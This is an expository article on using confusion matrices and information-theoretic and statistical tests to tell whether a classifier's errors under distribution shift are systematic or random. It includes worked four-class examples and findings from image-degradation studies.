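# Confusion matrices as evidence of systematic or random failure under distribution shift

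## What a confusion matrix shows when the data change

A confusion matrix is a table that compares a classifier's answers with the correct ones. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, as a spam filter sorts email into "spam" and "ordinary mail". To test it, people give it items whose classes they already know and count the outcomes. Each row of the table stands for a true class and each column for a predicted class, so the cell in the "spam" row and the "ordinary mail" column holds the number of spam messages that the filter let through. The cells on the diagonal count the correct answers. Psychologists made such tables before computer scientists did. In 1955, George Miller and Patricia Nicely published theirs, which showed which consonants listeners mistook for others.

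Accuracy, the usual summary of the table, is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of test items. It leaves out where the errors went, which matters most when a classifier is used on data unlike its training data. Accuracy then tends to fall, but the size of the fall doesn't show how the model is failing. The model may be choosing labels at random, giving the same answer to everything, or consistently applying a rule that fitted the training data and no longer fits. All of these can produce the same accuracy. The IEEE overview *Confusion matrices* ranks the table as the main diagnostic tool for classifiers because it keeps the whole pattern of errors, including their direction.

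### Rows, columns and chance

Suppose a filter reads 900 ordinary messages and 100 spam messages. It passes 855 of the ordinary messages and wrongly flags 45, and it catches 60 of the spam messages and misses 40. The two kinds of mistake are about equally common in the raw counts. Dividing each row by its total gives the row-normalised matrix, whose entries are the probabilities of each prediction for a given true class. The row for ordinary mail becomes 0.95 (passed) and 0.05 (flagged), and the row for spam becomes 0.40 (missed) and 0.60 (caught). The filter is therefore eight times as likely to misclassify a spam message as an ordinary one.

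The *confusion_matrix* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, has the same layout, with true classes in the rows, and divides each row by its total when the user sets normalize='true'. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, instead puts the true classes in the columns and divides every cell by the total number of items. Anyone who confuses the two layouts will mistake missed spam for false alarms. Readers can check a table of counts by adding up its rows, because when the true classes are in the rows, each row's total equals the number of test items in that class.

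Chance level is the accuracy to expect from guessing without looking at the input. With K equally frequent classes it is 1/K, or 25% for four classes, whether one guesses at random or always answers "class 1". Someone who picks class 1 with probability g₁, class 2 with probability g₂ and so on is right with probability g₁/K + g₂/K + …, which equals 1/K because the g's add up to one. When some classes are more frequent than others, always guessing the most common class gives the highest expected accuracy. Always answering "ordinary mail" would score 90% on the thousand messages above, and the filter, with 915 correct answers, scores 91.5%.

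### How the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and its test data. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the standard kinds of shift, using x for the input, y for its class, p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the label for any given input does not, so q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y | x) equals p(y | x). Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons of them.

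In label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x | y) equals p(x | y). For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms remain the same. Each normalised row of the confusion matrix describes how the model classifies examples of one true class, so under pure label shift the rows stay the same, apart from sampling noise, even though accuracy can change. If half of the thousand messages were spam, the same filter would correctly classify 475 ordinary and 300 spam messages. Its accuracy would drop from 91.5% to 77.5%, although its error rate on each class would be unchanged.

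For shortcuts, the most important change is in the link between some feature and the label, often called correlation shift. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes the usual way of studying it, in which the label is closely tied to an irrelevant attribute in the training images but not in the test images. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cows from camels. The model may rely on the background and then misclassify a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The paper classifies such cases as "subpopulation shift" and argues that neither covariate shift nor label shift describes them properly. A cow on sand is still a cow, so q(y | x) has not changed for the image as a whole. However, the probability of "cow" given the background has changed, and a model that looks only at the background depends on that probability.

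Under concept shift, the meaning of the label itself changes, as the names for soft drinks do from region to region in the United States. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same. Inspecting the pictures could not reveal this change. Detecting it would require new labels, which someone must always supply to build a confusion matrix on new data.

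### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is incidental to the task, so it may not predict the label in other data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) recounts the case of a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

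The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which exists only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The correlation may come from the world, since waterbirds spend more time near water, or from the way people gathered the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

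Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three definitions of a shortcut in current use: a feature that works on familiar data and fails under shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can disrupt. They add that the problem persists in larger models. They also prove that, for two-class tasks in which some feature gives the label exactly, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has a shortcut in their formal sense. That definition is so broad that learning a model has a shortcut tells us little unless we also know which shortcut it is.

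Test data drawn from the same source as the training data cannot show which feature a network relies on. In a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the training images and moons in the other two corners. A network could classify these images correctly by shape, number of white pixels or location, and only images that broke the pattern could show which it used. The network had learned location. Geirhos and colleagues stress that such a network still generalises, but in a direction nobody intended. Its errors can therefore have a structure.

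### Systematic and random failure

In a systematic failure, the errors follow a stable rule, so some identifiable property of the input predicts which wrong answer the model gives. For example, a model might call every animal on grass a cow. In a random failure, no identifiable property of the input predicts the errors, as if the model had tossed a coin over each picture.

The terms "systematic" and "random" come from measurement and engineering. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines systematic error as error that stays constant or varies predictably when a measurement is repeated, and random error as error that varies unpredictably. Repeating the same input is little help with an ordinary image classifier, which usually returns the same answer to the same picture every time, so the repetition has to come from different pictures that share a property. Language models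 do vary from run to run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model many times to separate a consistent bias towards one wrong option from random variation among the options, because consistent pursuit of a wrong goal and erratic behaviour pose different dangers.

Calling a failure random is also more provisional than calling it systematic, because it means only that nobody has yet found a property that predicts the errors. Finding one such property is enough to establish that the failure is systematic.

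### Three matrices with the same accuracy

The three matrices below are for a hypothetical task with four classes and 100 test items in each class. Each matrix has 100 correct answers out of 400, an accuracy of 25%, which is chance level.

Matrix A has 25 items in every cell.

| True class | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 | Predicted 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
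| 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A perfectly even confusion matrix looks like the result of random guessing. The natural interpretation is that the model extracts no useful information from the new data and that its errors are random.

In matrix B the model puts every item in class 1.

| True class | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 | Predicted 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
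| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that seems to fall back on a single answer rarely does so in every error. In *PROMPT*, Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026) asked a language model which of four ways a letter E was pointing. Under one version of the instructions, the model answered "right" in 63% of its errors, whichever way the letter faced.

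In matrix C, the model classifies every example of class 1 correctly, but it labels every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 4 and every 4 as a 2.

| True class | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 | Predicted 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

This model still separates the four classes without error, but it gives them the wrong names. Relabelling its outputs would produce a perfect classifier. The pattern suggests that the model follows a consistent rule whose outputs no longer match the labels.

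### Dependence on the class and dependence on the input

A confusion matrix can show only whether the predictions depend on the true class, not whether they depend on anything in the input at all. People who read these tables often confuse the two questions.

If the normalised rows differ, the predictions depend on the true class. In matrix C the rows differ completely, so an item's true class is enough to determine the model's prediction. In matrix A every row is 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, and in matrix B every row is 1, 0, 0, 0. In both, knowing the true class does not help determine the model's prediction.

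A classifier receives only the input, so predictions that depend on the class must also depend on the input. But predictions can depend on the input without depending on the class. The star-and-moon network of Geirhos and colleagues had learned a definite rule about location, yet it scored like random guessing once location no longer tracked shape. A table as flat as matrix A can likewise hide a consistent shortcut. Matrix B is ambiguous too. The model may ignore its input entirely, or it may respond to something that all 400 test items share, such as snow in the background. Its errors are systematic in either case because they are predictable, even though its answers carry no information about the class. A confusion matrix cannot distinguish between these explanations because it records only the true and predicted labels.

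The distinction matters in practice because an investigator can test for a consistent wrong rule. If a model seems to call whatever stands on grass a cow, the investigator can predict that it will call a goat on a lawn a cow, count how often cows and grass appear together in the training data, and paste the same cow onto sand to see whether the answer changes. The pasting is necessary because a model may rely on only some of the spurious correlations in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026) makes this point, and its method first looks for such correlations in the data and then tests causally which ones the model uses.

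Systematic and random failures also differ in how they can be repaired. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines such a failure as one related deterministically to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. In *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) write that in software that extracts facts from medical records, one correction, such as adding a missing dictionary term, can clear up many systematic errors at once. Random errors have no common cause, and they advise developers to describe these errors, decide whether the remaining rate is acceptable, and stop there.

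However, noise is unpredictable only for individual items. *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, reproduces a note from an engineering standard saying that engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures reasonably well, but not the rate of systematic ones. Something similar is true of classifiers. A model that guesses at random among four equally frequent classes will score about 25% on each large batch, while one that identifies animals by the background could score anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on which animals appear against which backgrounds.

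## Measures and tests that separate structured errors from chance

Matrices A, B and C have quite different error patterns but the same accuracy, 25%. They also have the same Cohen's kappa and Matthews correlation coefficient, two popular corrections of accuracy. Two quantities from information theory distinguish the matrices, and statistical tests can then show whether a pattern is too strong to be due to chance in the test sample.

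### Kappa and the Matthews coefficient

Cohen's kappa measures how far accuracy exceeds the level that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the accuracy. The term p_e is the accuracy to expect from a model that gives out its labels in the same proportions but without regard to the true class. To find it, one multiplies each class's share of the test items by its share of the predictions and adds up the products. In A, B and C every class makes up a quarter of the items, so p_e is 0.25 however the predictions fall, and kappa is 0. The same thing happens on any test set with K equally frequent classes. There p_e is always 1/K, and kappa is just accuracy on a different scale. (Kappa between two classifiers, which measures whether they fail on the same items, is a separate use of the formula and comes later.)

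Dembélé (2025), in *The Eigenvalues Entropy as a Classifier Evaluation Measure*, gives the multiclass Matthews coefficient in terms of counts. With n test items, d correct answers, row totals r_k and column totals c_k, it is

MCC = (n·d − Σ r_k c_k) / √[(n² − Σ r_k²)(n² − Σ c_k²)]

For matrix A, the numerator of the Matthews coefficient is 400 × 100 − 4 × 100 × 100 = 0. The numerator is also 0 for matrices B and C. For matrix B, the denominator is 0 too, because all 400 predictions fall in one column, so the coefficient is undefined and analysts set it to 0 by convention. The numerator equals n²(p_o − p_e), so wherever both coefficients are defined, the Matthews coefficient is 0 exactly when kappa is.

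Jurman and Furlanello (2010), in *A unifying view for performance measures in multi-class prediction*, say a main advantage of the Matthews coefficient is that it equals 0 whenever classification is random. But a coefficient of 0 is not evidence that a model is guessing, because the model behind matrix C separates the four classes perfectly and still scores 0.

### Prediction entropy and mutual information

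Prediction entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its answers over the classes. If q_j is the share of predictions that go to class j, it is

H = −Σ q_j log₂ q_j

Entropy is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Finding out which of four equally common labels a model gave takes two such questions, so the entropy of the predictions in A and C is 2 bits. In B the model always predicts "class 1", so finding out the label takes no questions and the entropy is 0.

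Mutual information is the number of bits that the true class gives about the prediction. With p_ij for the share of all items in row i and column j, and p_i for the share in row i as a whole, it is

I = Σ p_ij log₂ [p_ij / (p_i q_j)]

where empty cells contribute nothing. It also equals the prediction entropy minus the entropy that remains, on average, once one knows the true class. In matrix A, knowing the class leaves all four labels equally likely, so the remaining entropy is still 2 bits and the mutual information is 0. In B there was no entropy to remove. In C the class determines the prediction completely, and the mutual information is the full 2 bits.

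| Measure | Matrix A | Matrix B | Matrix C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0 |
| Prediction entropy | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Prediction entropy does not separate A from C, and mutual information does not separate A from B, so neither measure would be enough alone.

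Real tables usually fall somewhere in between. Mutual information is not proportional to the share of items that follow a rule, so a fairly low value can come from a rule that governs a large part of the model's behaviour. Suppose a model applies the rule of matrix C to half of its inputs and guesses on the rest. On average, 62.5% of each row then falls in one cell and 12.5% in each of the others. Accuracy is still 25%, but the mutual information is 0.45 bits, less than a quarter of the maximum.

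High mutual information does not show that a classifier's answers are correct either. Hu, He and Yuan (2011), in *Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications*, point out that it does not always rise when the counts on the diagonal rise, and they treat this as a shortcoming in a measure for ranking classifiers. In matrix C, for example, if the model began to classify half of the 2s correctly and still called the other half 3s, accuracy would rise from 25% to 37.5%, but mutual information would fall from 2 bits to about 1.66. The same property makes the measure useful for testing whether a failing classifier follows a rule, because its value does not depend on which names the model gives to the classes.

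### The entropy triangle

Prediction entropy and mutual information fit together in one sum. For K classes, the largest possible prediction entropy is log₂ K bits, and it splits into three parts that are never negative:

log₂ K = (log₂ K − H) + I + (H − I)

For a model with K classes, log₂ K can be split into three parts. The first measures how unevenly the model uses its labels, the second is mutual information, and the third is the scatter in the predictions that the true class does not account for. Dividing each part by log₂ K gives three shares that add up to one, so they can be plotted as a point in an equilateral triangle. *Assessing Information Transmission in Data Transformations with the Channel Multivariate Entropy Triangle* (Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno, 2017) sets out this decomposition and plot.

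Matrices A, B and C lie at the three corners of the triangle. A has only scatter, B only unevenness and C only mutual information. The model that follows C's rule half the time lies on the edge between A and C, a little under a quarter of the way from A to C. Plotting a classifier before and after a shift would show which corner it moves towards as its accuracy falls.

This version of the triangle covers only the predictions. The more common version adds a matching sum for the true classes, which changes where some tables fall. Matrix B then lies halfway along the bottom edge, because its predictions are as uneven as possible but its true classes are balanced. A perfect classifier occupies the same corner as matrix C in both versions, so readers also need the accuracy.

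In an earlier paper, *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful* (2014), Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno applied the triangle to a competition in which ten entrants used magnetic recordings of brain activity to identify which of five kinds of video a person was watching. Conditions differed between the training and test recordings. The winner classified 68.0% of the test items correctly, and its confusion matrix had 0.95 bits of mutual information. The fourth-place entry classified only 62.2% correctly, but its matrix had 1.03 bits. It tended to confuse classes within the same broader category, such as two sorts of short clip, and less often mistook a short clip for a long film. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno argue that this entry should have won. Whether it should have depends on the classifier's purpose, but the example shows that a less accurate model can make more structured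 errors.

### Confusion entropy

Mutual information treats correct and incorrect cells alike. Confusion entropy (CEN) measures disorder only in the error cells, including both members of each class that were assigned elsewhere and cases wrongly assigned to it. *Enhancing Confusion Entropy (CEN) for binary and multiclass classification* (Delgado and Núñez-González, 2019) gives the calculation. For each class j, s_j is the row total plus the column total. Dividing each error count in that row and column by s_j gives a proportion x, which contributes −x log x, with logarithms to base 2(K − 1). The sum of these terms is the confusion entropy of the class, and the overall value is the average over classes, weighted by s_j / 2n.

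In matrix C, the row and column totals for class 2 add up to 200. All 100 class 2 items are classified as class 3, and 100 class 4 items are classified as class 2. This gives two proportions of 0.5, which together contribute 0.39. Classes 3 and 4 have the same value, and class 1, which has no errors, has a value of 0. The average for matrix C is 0.29, compared with 0.34 for matrix B and 0.87 for matrix A.

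CEN separates errors concentrated in a few class pairs from errors spread across many, and its class-by-class values show which classes have the most scattered errors. However, it barely separates B from C. A low value can mean either that errors are orderly or that there are very few of them, since a perfect classifier scores 0. Jurman, Riccadonna and Furlanello (2012), in *A Comparison of MCC and CEN Error Measures in Multi-Class Prediction*, add that CEN has no single value for random guessing, so there is no fixed baseline. With two classes, it can even exceed its supposed maximum of 1. In an example from Delgado and Núñez-González with six items in each class, CEN is 1.00 when the model gets half of them right, 1.06 when it gets a third right, and 1.00 again when it gets none right. They propose a modified version that stays within the range by counting correct items once in s_j instead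 of twice.

Jurman and colleagues recommend the Matthews coefficient for general use, partly because a transformed version of it had a correlation of 0.994 with CEN over 200,000 simulated matrices. But they filled the error cells of each matrix with random numbers from a single range. Tables like B and C would almost never appear in such a simulation, so the correlation is little evidence of how closely the two measures agree when a model's errors are structured.

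### Testing whether predictions depend on the class

Even a model that guesses will produce a slightly uneven table. The chi-squared test of independence measures whether the unevenness is larger than chance would explain. If predictions do not depend on the true class, the expected count in row i and column j is

E_ij = r_i c_j / n

The test compares the expected counts E_ij with the observed counts O_ij through the statistic X² = Σ (O_ij − E_ij)² / E_ij. The G-test does the same with G = 2 Σ O_ij ln(O_ij / E_ij). When predictions and classes are independent and the sample is large, both statistics follow a chi-squared distribution with (K − 1)² degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can vary freely once the row and column totals are fixed. With four classes there are 9 degrees of freedom, and chance alone produces a statistic above 16.9 only 5% of the time. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected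 Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, notes that G is 2n times the mutual information in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms and equal to about 1.44 bits. The G-test therefore tests whether mutual information is zero.

Both statistics are 0 for matrices A and B. In matrix B, the model uses only one column, so the test has no degrees of freedom and could never reject the null hypothesis. For matrix C, X² is 1,200 and G is 1,109.

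However, the test can give a significant result even when the errors have no structure, because correct answers also make the predictions depend on the class. For example, a model might get 40 out of 100 right in each of four classes and spread its mistakes evenly, with 20 in every error cell. The expected count is 25 in every cell, so the diagonal cells contribute 36 to X² and the error cells 12. The total of 48 is far above the significance threshold, but only because the model's accuracy is above chance.

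Significance also does not measure the strength of a pattern. With 10 classes and 100,000 test items, the G-test rejects independence once the mutual information exceeds about 0.0007 bits. On a large test set, the size of the mutual information therefore matters more than whether the test rejects independence.

### Testing the errors alone

To find out whether the errors have a structure, an analyst has to take the diagonal out of the comparison. The quasi-independence model does so by giving each diagonal cell a parameter of its own, so that the model fits the correct answers exactly, as *A Markov Basis for Conditional Test of Common Diagonal Effect* (2008) explains. Statisticians commonly use it on tables with a heavy diagonal, such as a comparison of two pathologists' diagnoses of the same tissue samples. For the error cells, the expected count is a product:

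E_ij = a_i b_j, for i ≠ j

The factor a_i reflects how many errors class i produces, and b_j reflects how often label j is given as a wrong answer. Software chooses the factors so that the expected errors in every row and column add up to the observed totals. If the model fits, the distribution of errors across labels depends only on how common each label is as a wrong answer. A misclassified 2 and a misclassified 3 may both tend to be labeled 1, but only because 1 is a common wrong answer in general.

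The table with 40 correct answers per class and matrix A both fit this model exactly. Matrix B also fits, because all of its errors land in column 1 and b₁ accounts for them. Matrix C does not fit. No errors involve class 1, and each of the other classes produces 100 errors and receives 100. If these errors followed popularity, each of the six error cells connecting classes 2, 3 and 4 would hold 50. Instead, three hold 100 and three hold 0, which gives an X² of 300. Excluding class 1 leaves only one degree of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is 3.8.

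The test separates a general preference for certain labels from a specific link between a true class and a wrong answer. The link is the better clue to a rule that distinguishes the classes. A good fit does not prove that failure is random, because matrix B fits well even though the model behind it fails in a thoroughly predictable way.

The null hypothesis of Bowker's test of symmetry is that items of class i called j are as common as items of class j called i. The statistic adds up (O_ij − O_ji)² / (O_ij + O_ji) over all pairs of classes. If the hypothesis is true, it follows a chi-squared distribution with K(K − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, according to *A measure of departure from symmetry via the Fisher-Rao distance* (2024). Matrices B and C each have three pairs in which 100 items go one way and none the other, and each pair contributes 100. The statistic is therefore 300 for both, so the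 test does not separate a model that always gives the same answer from a model with a consistent wrong rule.

| Test statistic | Matrix A | Matrix B | Matrix C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (X²) | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Quasi-independence (X²) | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Symmetry (Bowker) | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Symmetry can also hold when the errors are completely regular. On a test set with equal numbers of 1s and 2s, a model that called every 1 a 2 and every 2 a 1 would have a Bowker statistic of 0. The test uses raw counts, so its result also depends on how many items of each class the test set contains. For the spam filter in the previous section, with 45 ordinary messages flagged and 40 spam messages missed, the statistic is only 0.29, although the filter is eight times as likely to misclassify a spam message as an ordinary one.

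A looser model, quasi-symmetry, deals with some of this by allowing for the popularity of labels and for resemblance between pairs of classes, as long as the resemblance is equal in both directions. Matrix B fits this model, but matrix C does not, because its errors run in one direction, from class 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 2.

### Comparing rows before and after a shift

The tests so far apply to a single table. When labelled data exist from both before and after a shift, comparing the two tables row by row is more informative. Label shift alone does not change the normalised rows, so a clear change in a row means that something else has changed.

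Suppose that a model classified 100 examples of class 2 from the original source and 100 from the new one.

| Class 2 items | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 | Predicted 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 2 | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| After the shift | 2 | 60 | 30 | 8 |

An ordinary chi-squared test on this small table has K − 1 degrees of freedom, here 3. The statistic is 12.9 against a threshold of 7.8, and 10 of the 12.9 come from the column for class 3. The test responds to the number of errors as well as to how they are distributed among the wrong classes, so this result alone does not show that the shift pushes errors toward class 3 in particular. Excluding the correct predictions leaves 2, 10 and 8 errors before the shift and 2, 30 and 8 after it. The statistic then drops to 3.75, below the threshold of 6.0 for two degrees of freedom. The data establish that the model now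 makes more errors on class 2, but not that the distribution of those errors among the other classes has changed.

Two of the six expected counts in that last comparison are 1.3 and 2.7, too small for the chi-squared distribution to be reliable. *Testing the significance of assuming homogeneity in contingency-tables/cross-tabulations* (2012) describes a simulation that avoids this problem. The simulation pools the samples to estimate a common set of proportions, draws many artificial samples of the original sizes from it, and counts how often they differ from those proportions by at least as much as the real samples do.

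*Exact tests to compare contingency tables under quasi-independence and quasi-symmetry* (Bocci and Rapallo, 2017) presents a test for whole tables that compares one quasi-independence model for all the tables with a separate model for each. The common model also assumes that the row totals keep the same proportions, so label shift alone can make the test reject it. The row-by-row comparison avoids this problem. Subtracting one normalised matrix from the other gives the confusion difference matrix, which is most useful for spotting predictions concentrated in a few classes.

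### Small samples

Mutual information cannot be negative. If the true value is zero, random unevenness in the counts can therefore only push the estimate up, as *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains. Bâ gives the size of the effect for a table with r rows and s columns as about (r − 1)(s − 1)/2n nats. For a square confusion matrix with N items, that is

bias ≈ (K − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits

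With 10 classes and 1,000 items, the upward bias in estimated mutual information between true and predicted labels is 0.06 bits, which is negligible compared with the maximum of 3.3 bits. With 16 classes and 160 items, the bias is about 1 bit out of a maximum of 4, so a model that guessed at random would appear to have extracted about a quarter of the available information.

Subtracting the bias improves the estimate as long as the sample is not too small. The subtraction does not change the result of a G-test, because the chi-squared threshold already allows for the bias. The column count used to calculate the bias should include only labels that the model uses. Matrix B has one such column and therefore no bias, so subtracting the bias for four columns would make its information estimate negative.

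The formula is an approximation for large samples, and it is rough for 160 items in 256 cells. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), the correction averaged 0.11 bits on well-filled tables, less than the variation between repeated training runs. On the sparsest tables it averaged 3.7 bits and produced estimates as low as −3.2, although mutual information cannot be negative. *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which every item gets a different label. The standard formula then gives the maximum possible information, whatever the true classes are. This would happen if a model with a thousand labels put twenty photographs into twenty different classes, even if it chose the labels at random.

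A permutation test does not need the large-sample formula. The analyst keeps the predictions fixed, shuffles the true labels among the items, and computes the mutual information of the resulting table. Shuffling breaks any link between class and prediction but preserves all row and column totals. After 999 shuffles, for example, the analyst counts the shuffled tables with at least as much mutual information as the real one, adds one, and divides by 1,000 to get the p-value. If the data are grouped, the labels in each group should move together. If the test set contains ten frames from each video, the analyst should swap the labels of whole videos, because ten similar frames are not independent evidence.

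The average over the shuffled tables also estimates the bias. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, a neuroscience study, subtracted this average from its measurements and found that the result is slightly too low when the true information is high. This underestimate is fairly harmless in a search for structured errors, since it makes strong patterns look a little weaker but does not create false ones.

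Shuffling all the labels tests independence, so correct answers can make the result significant, as they do in the chi-squared test. A test of the errors alone has to generate random tables with the same diagonal and the same error totals for each row and column. Bocci and Rapallo's method does this by making small changes that preserve these numbers. They recommend it because the usual approximation can mislead in quasi-independence models even when samples are moderately large. With three classes, the only kind of change moves one error in each row, so that more errors go one way around the circle of classes and fewer go the other way. Matrix C reduces to this case because its first class has no errors. Exactly 101 tables have its diagonal and error totals, and C is one of the two most extreme, with all 300 errors going the same way around.

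### Testing individual cells

Once a test has shown that the errors are structured, analysts usually use residuals to find the cells responsible. A cell's residual, (O − E)/√E, measures how far its observed count O lies from its expected count E in units of typical random variation. Bumra (2026), in *Clearing Up Confusion*, draws confusion matrices as mosaics, with tiles sized in proportion to the counts and coloured by their residuals from independence.

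Independence is a poor baseline for finding suspicious errors. In the table with 40 correct answers in each diagonal cell and 20 errors in every other cell, each diagonal cell has a residual of +3 and each error cell a residual of −1. Every error cell looks unusually low because the correct answers raise the expected counts. Under quasi-independence, all of these residuals are 0. In matrix C, quasi-independence gives residuals of +7.1 for the three nonempty error cells and −7.1 for the three empty cells opposite them across the diagonal.

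A confusion matrix with 10 classes has 90 error cells. If an analyst tests each at the 5% level, four or five will look significant on average even when the errors have no structure. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests and here requires a p-value below about 0.0006. This strict threshold can hide real patterns when there are few items per class. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the cells it flags.

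Simulation is a third option, and it accounts for the links between cells. The analyst records the largest residual from each random table and counts a cell in the real table as significant if its residual exceeds 95% of these maxima. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* applied the same idea to moments in time instead of cells, and accepted a result only if it exceeded the highest value that 100 shuffles had produced at any moment. With enough labelled data, it is easier to search half of the test items for the most suspicious cell and then test only that cell on the other half, where it needs no correction.

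## Predictions that pile up in one or a few classes

When a classifier meets unfamiliar data, its predictions often pile up in one or a few columns of the confusion matrix. Matrix B is the extreme case. More often, two or three labels receive most of the predictions, and prediction entropy falls but stays above zero. Accuracy on a balanced test set then drifts towards chance level, as it would if the model were guessing at random. Random guessing would not favour particular labels, however, so which labels the model over-predicts is a clue to what went wrong.

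### Networks and people on degraded images

Early controlled evidence comes from *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), in which people and neural networks sorted the same kinds of degraded photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as bottle, dog, car and oven. Each class had the same number of images. People saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The three networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, had learned from ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 narrow classes. The researchers grouped the relevant ImageNet classes under the everyday ones, so any of more than a hundred dog breeds counted as "dog".

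The noise experiment reduced each image to 30% contrast and added a random number between −w and w to the brightness of every pixel, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Raising w from 0 to 0.1 cut VGG-16's accuracy from 89.9% to 44.0%, GoogLeNet's from 81.7% to 34.0% and AlexNet's from 70.0% to 19.3%. Human accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%.

At a width of 0.35, people were still right 45.6% of the time, while the networks were at chance level (6.25% for 16 classes). AlexNet classified 92.32% of the images as "bottle" and GoogLeNet 85.71%, while VGG-16 classified 62.50% as "dog". From a width of 0.6 upwards, AlexNet and GoogLeNet classified almost every image as "bottle", and their prediction entropy was close to 0 out of a possible 4 bits. People still spread their answers across the classes, even at a width of 0.6, where they were right only 16.8% of the time.

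*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of image manipulation and 82,880 human trials, with ResNet-152 and VGG-19 replacing AlexNet and VGG-16. The networks' predictions again fell into fewer classes as the images got worse, while people's responses did not.

Part of this contrast might arise because people were told to guess when unsure, whereas a network always gives its most probable label. To test this, the researchers had ResNet-50 sample its answers from its output probabilities, which they flattened until the answers were as evenly spread as people's. Its accuracy at a noise width of 0.1 then fell below 10%, compared with 75% for people. Guessing more like a person would therefore hide the pile-up without bringing the network closer to human performance.

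A weak signal also doesn't always produce a pile-up. Networks trained on a distortion had a prediction entropy close to 4 bits on images with that distortion, even at levels where they made many mistakes. This may be partly because their training gave all 16 classes equal weight.

### The confusion difference matrix

At a noise width of 0.1, the networks made far more errors than people, so subtracting one confusion matrix from the other would mostly show the difference in accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues therefore compared people and networks at noise levels that gave them similar accuracy. Accuracy was about 45.6% at a noise width of 0.35 for people, 0.06 for AlexNet, 0.08 for GoogLeNet and 0.10 for VGG-16.

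Each cell of the confusion difference matrix holds the human percentage minus the network's percentage. A binomial test checks whether each difference is larger than chance would explain. For example, people saw 120 undistorted colour pictures of cats and clicked "cat" for 93 of them, or 77.5%, while VGG-16 answered "cat" for 96.8%. The test gives the probability of a count at least as unusual as 93 out of 120 if the true rate were 96.8%. With 16 classes and 17 possible responses (people sometimes failed to click), there are 272 cells, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the 5% threshold to about 0.0002. For a set of nine matrices, the threshold is about 0.00002.

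When accuracy was about 80%, few cells differed significantly. At 45.6% and 16.8%, many differed, as the networks increasingly favoured a few labels. So the pile-up begins well before accuracy falls to chance, and comparing accuracy alone would not show it.

The test treats the network's percentage as exact, although that percentage also comes from a sample, so the test somewhat overstates the significance of each difference. The researchers used it to pick out cells worth attention, not as a formal hypothesis test. Their plots put the true classes in the columns, so an overused label appears as a full row.

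### Reversion to a constant answer

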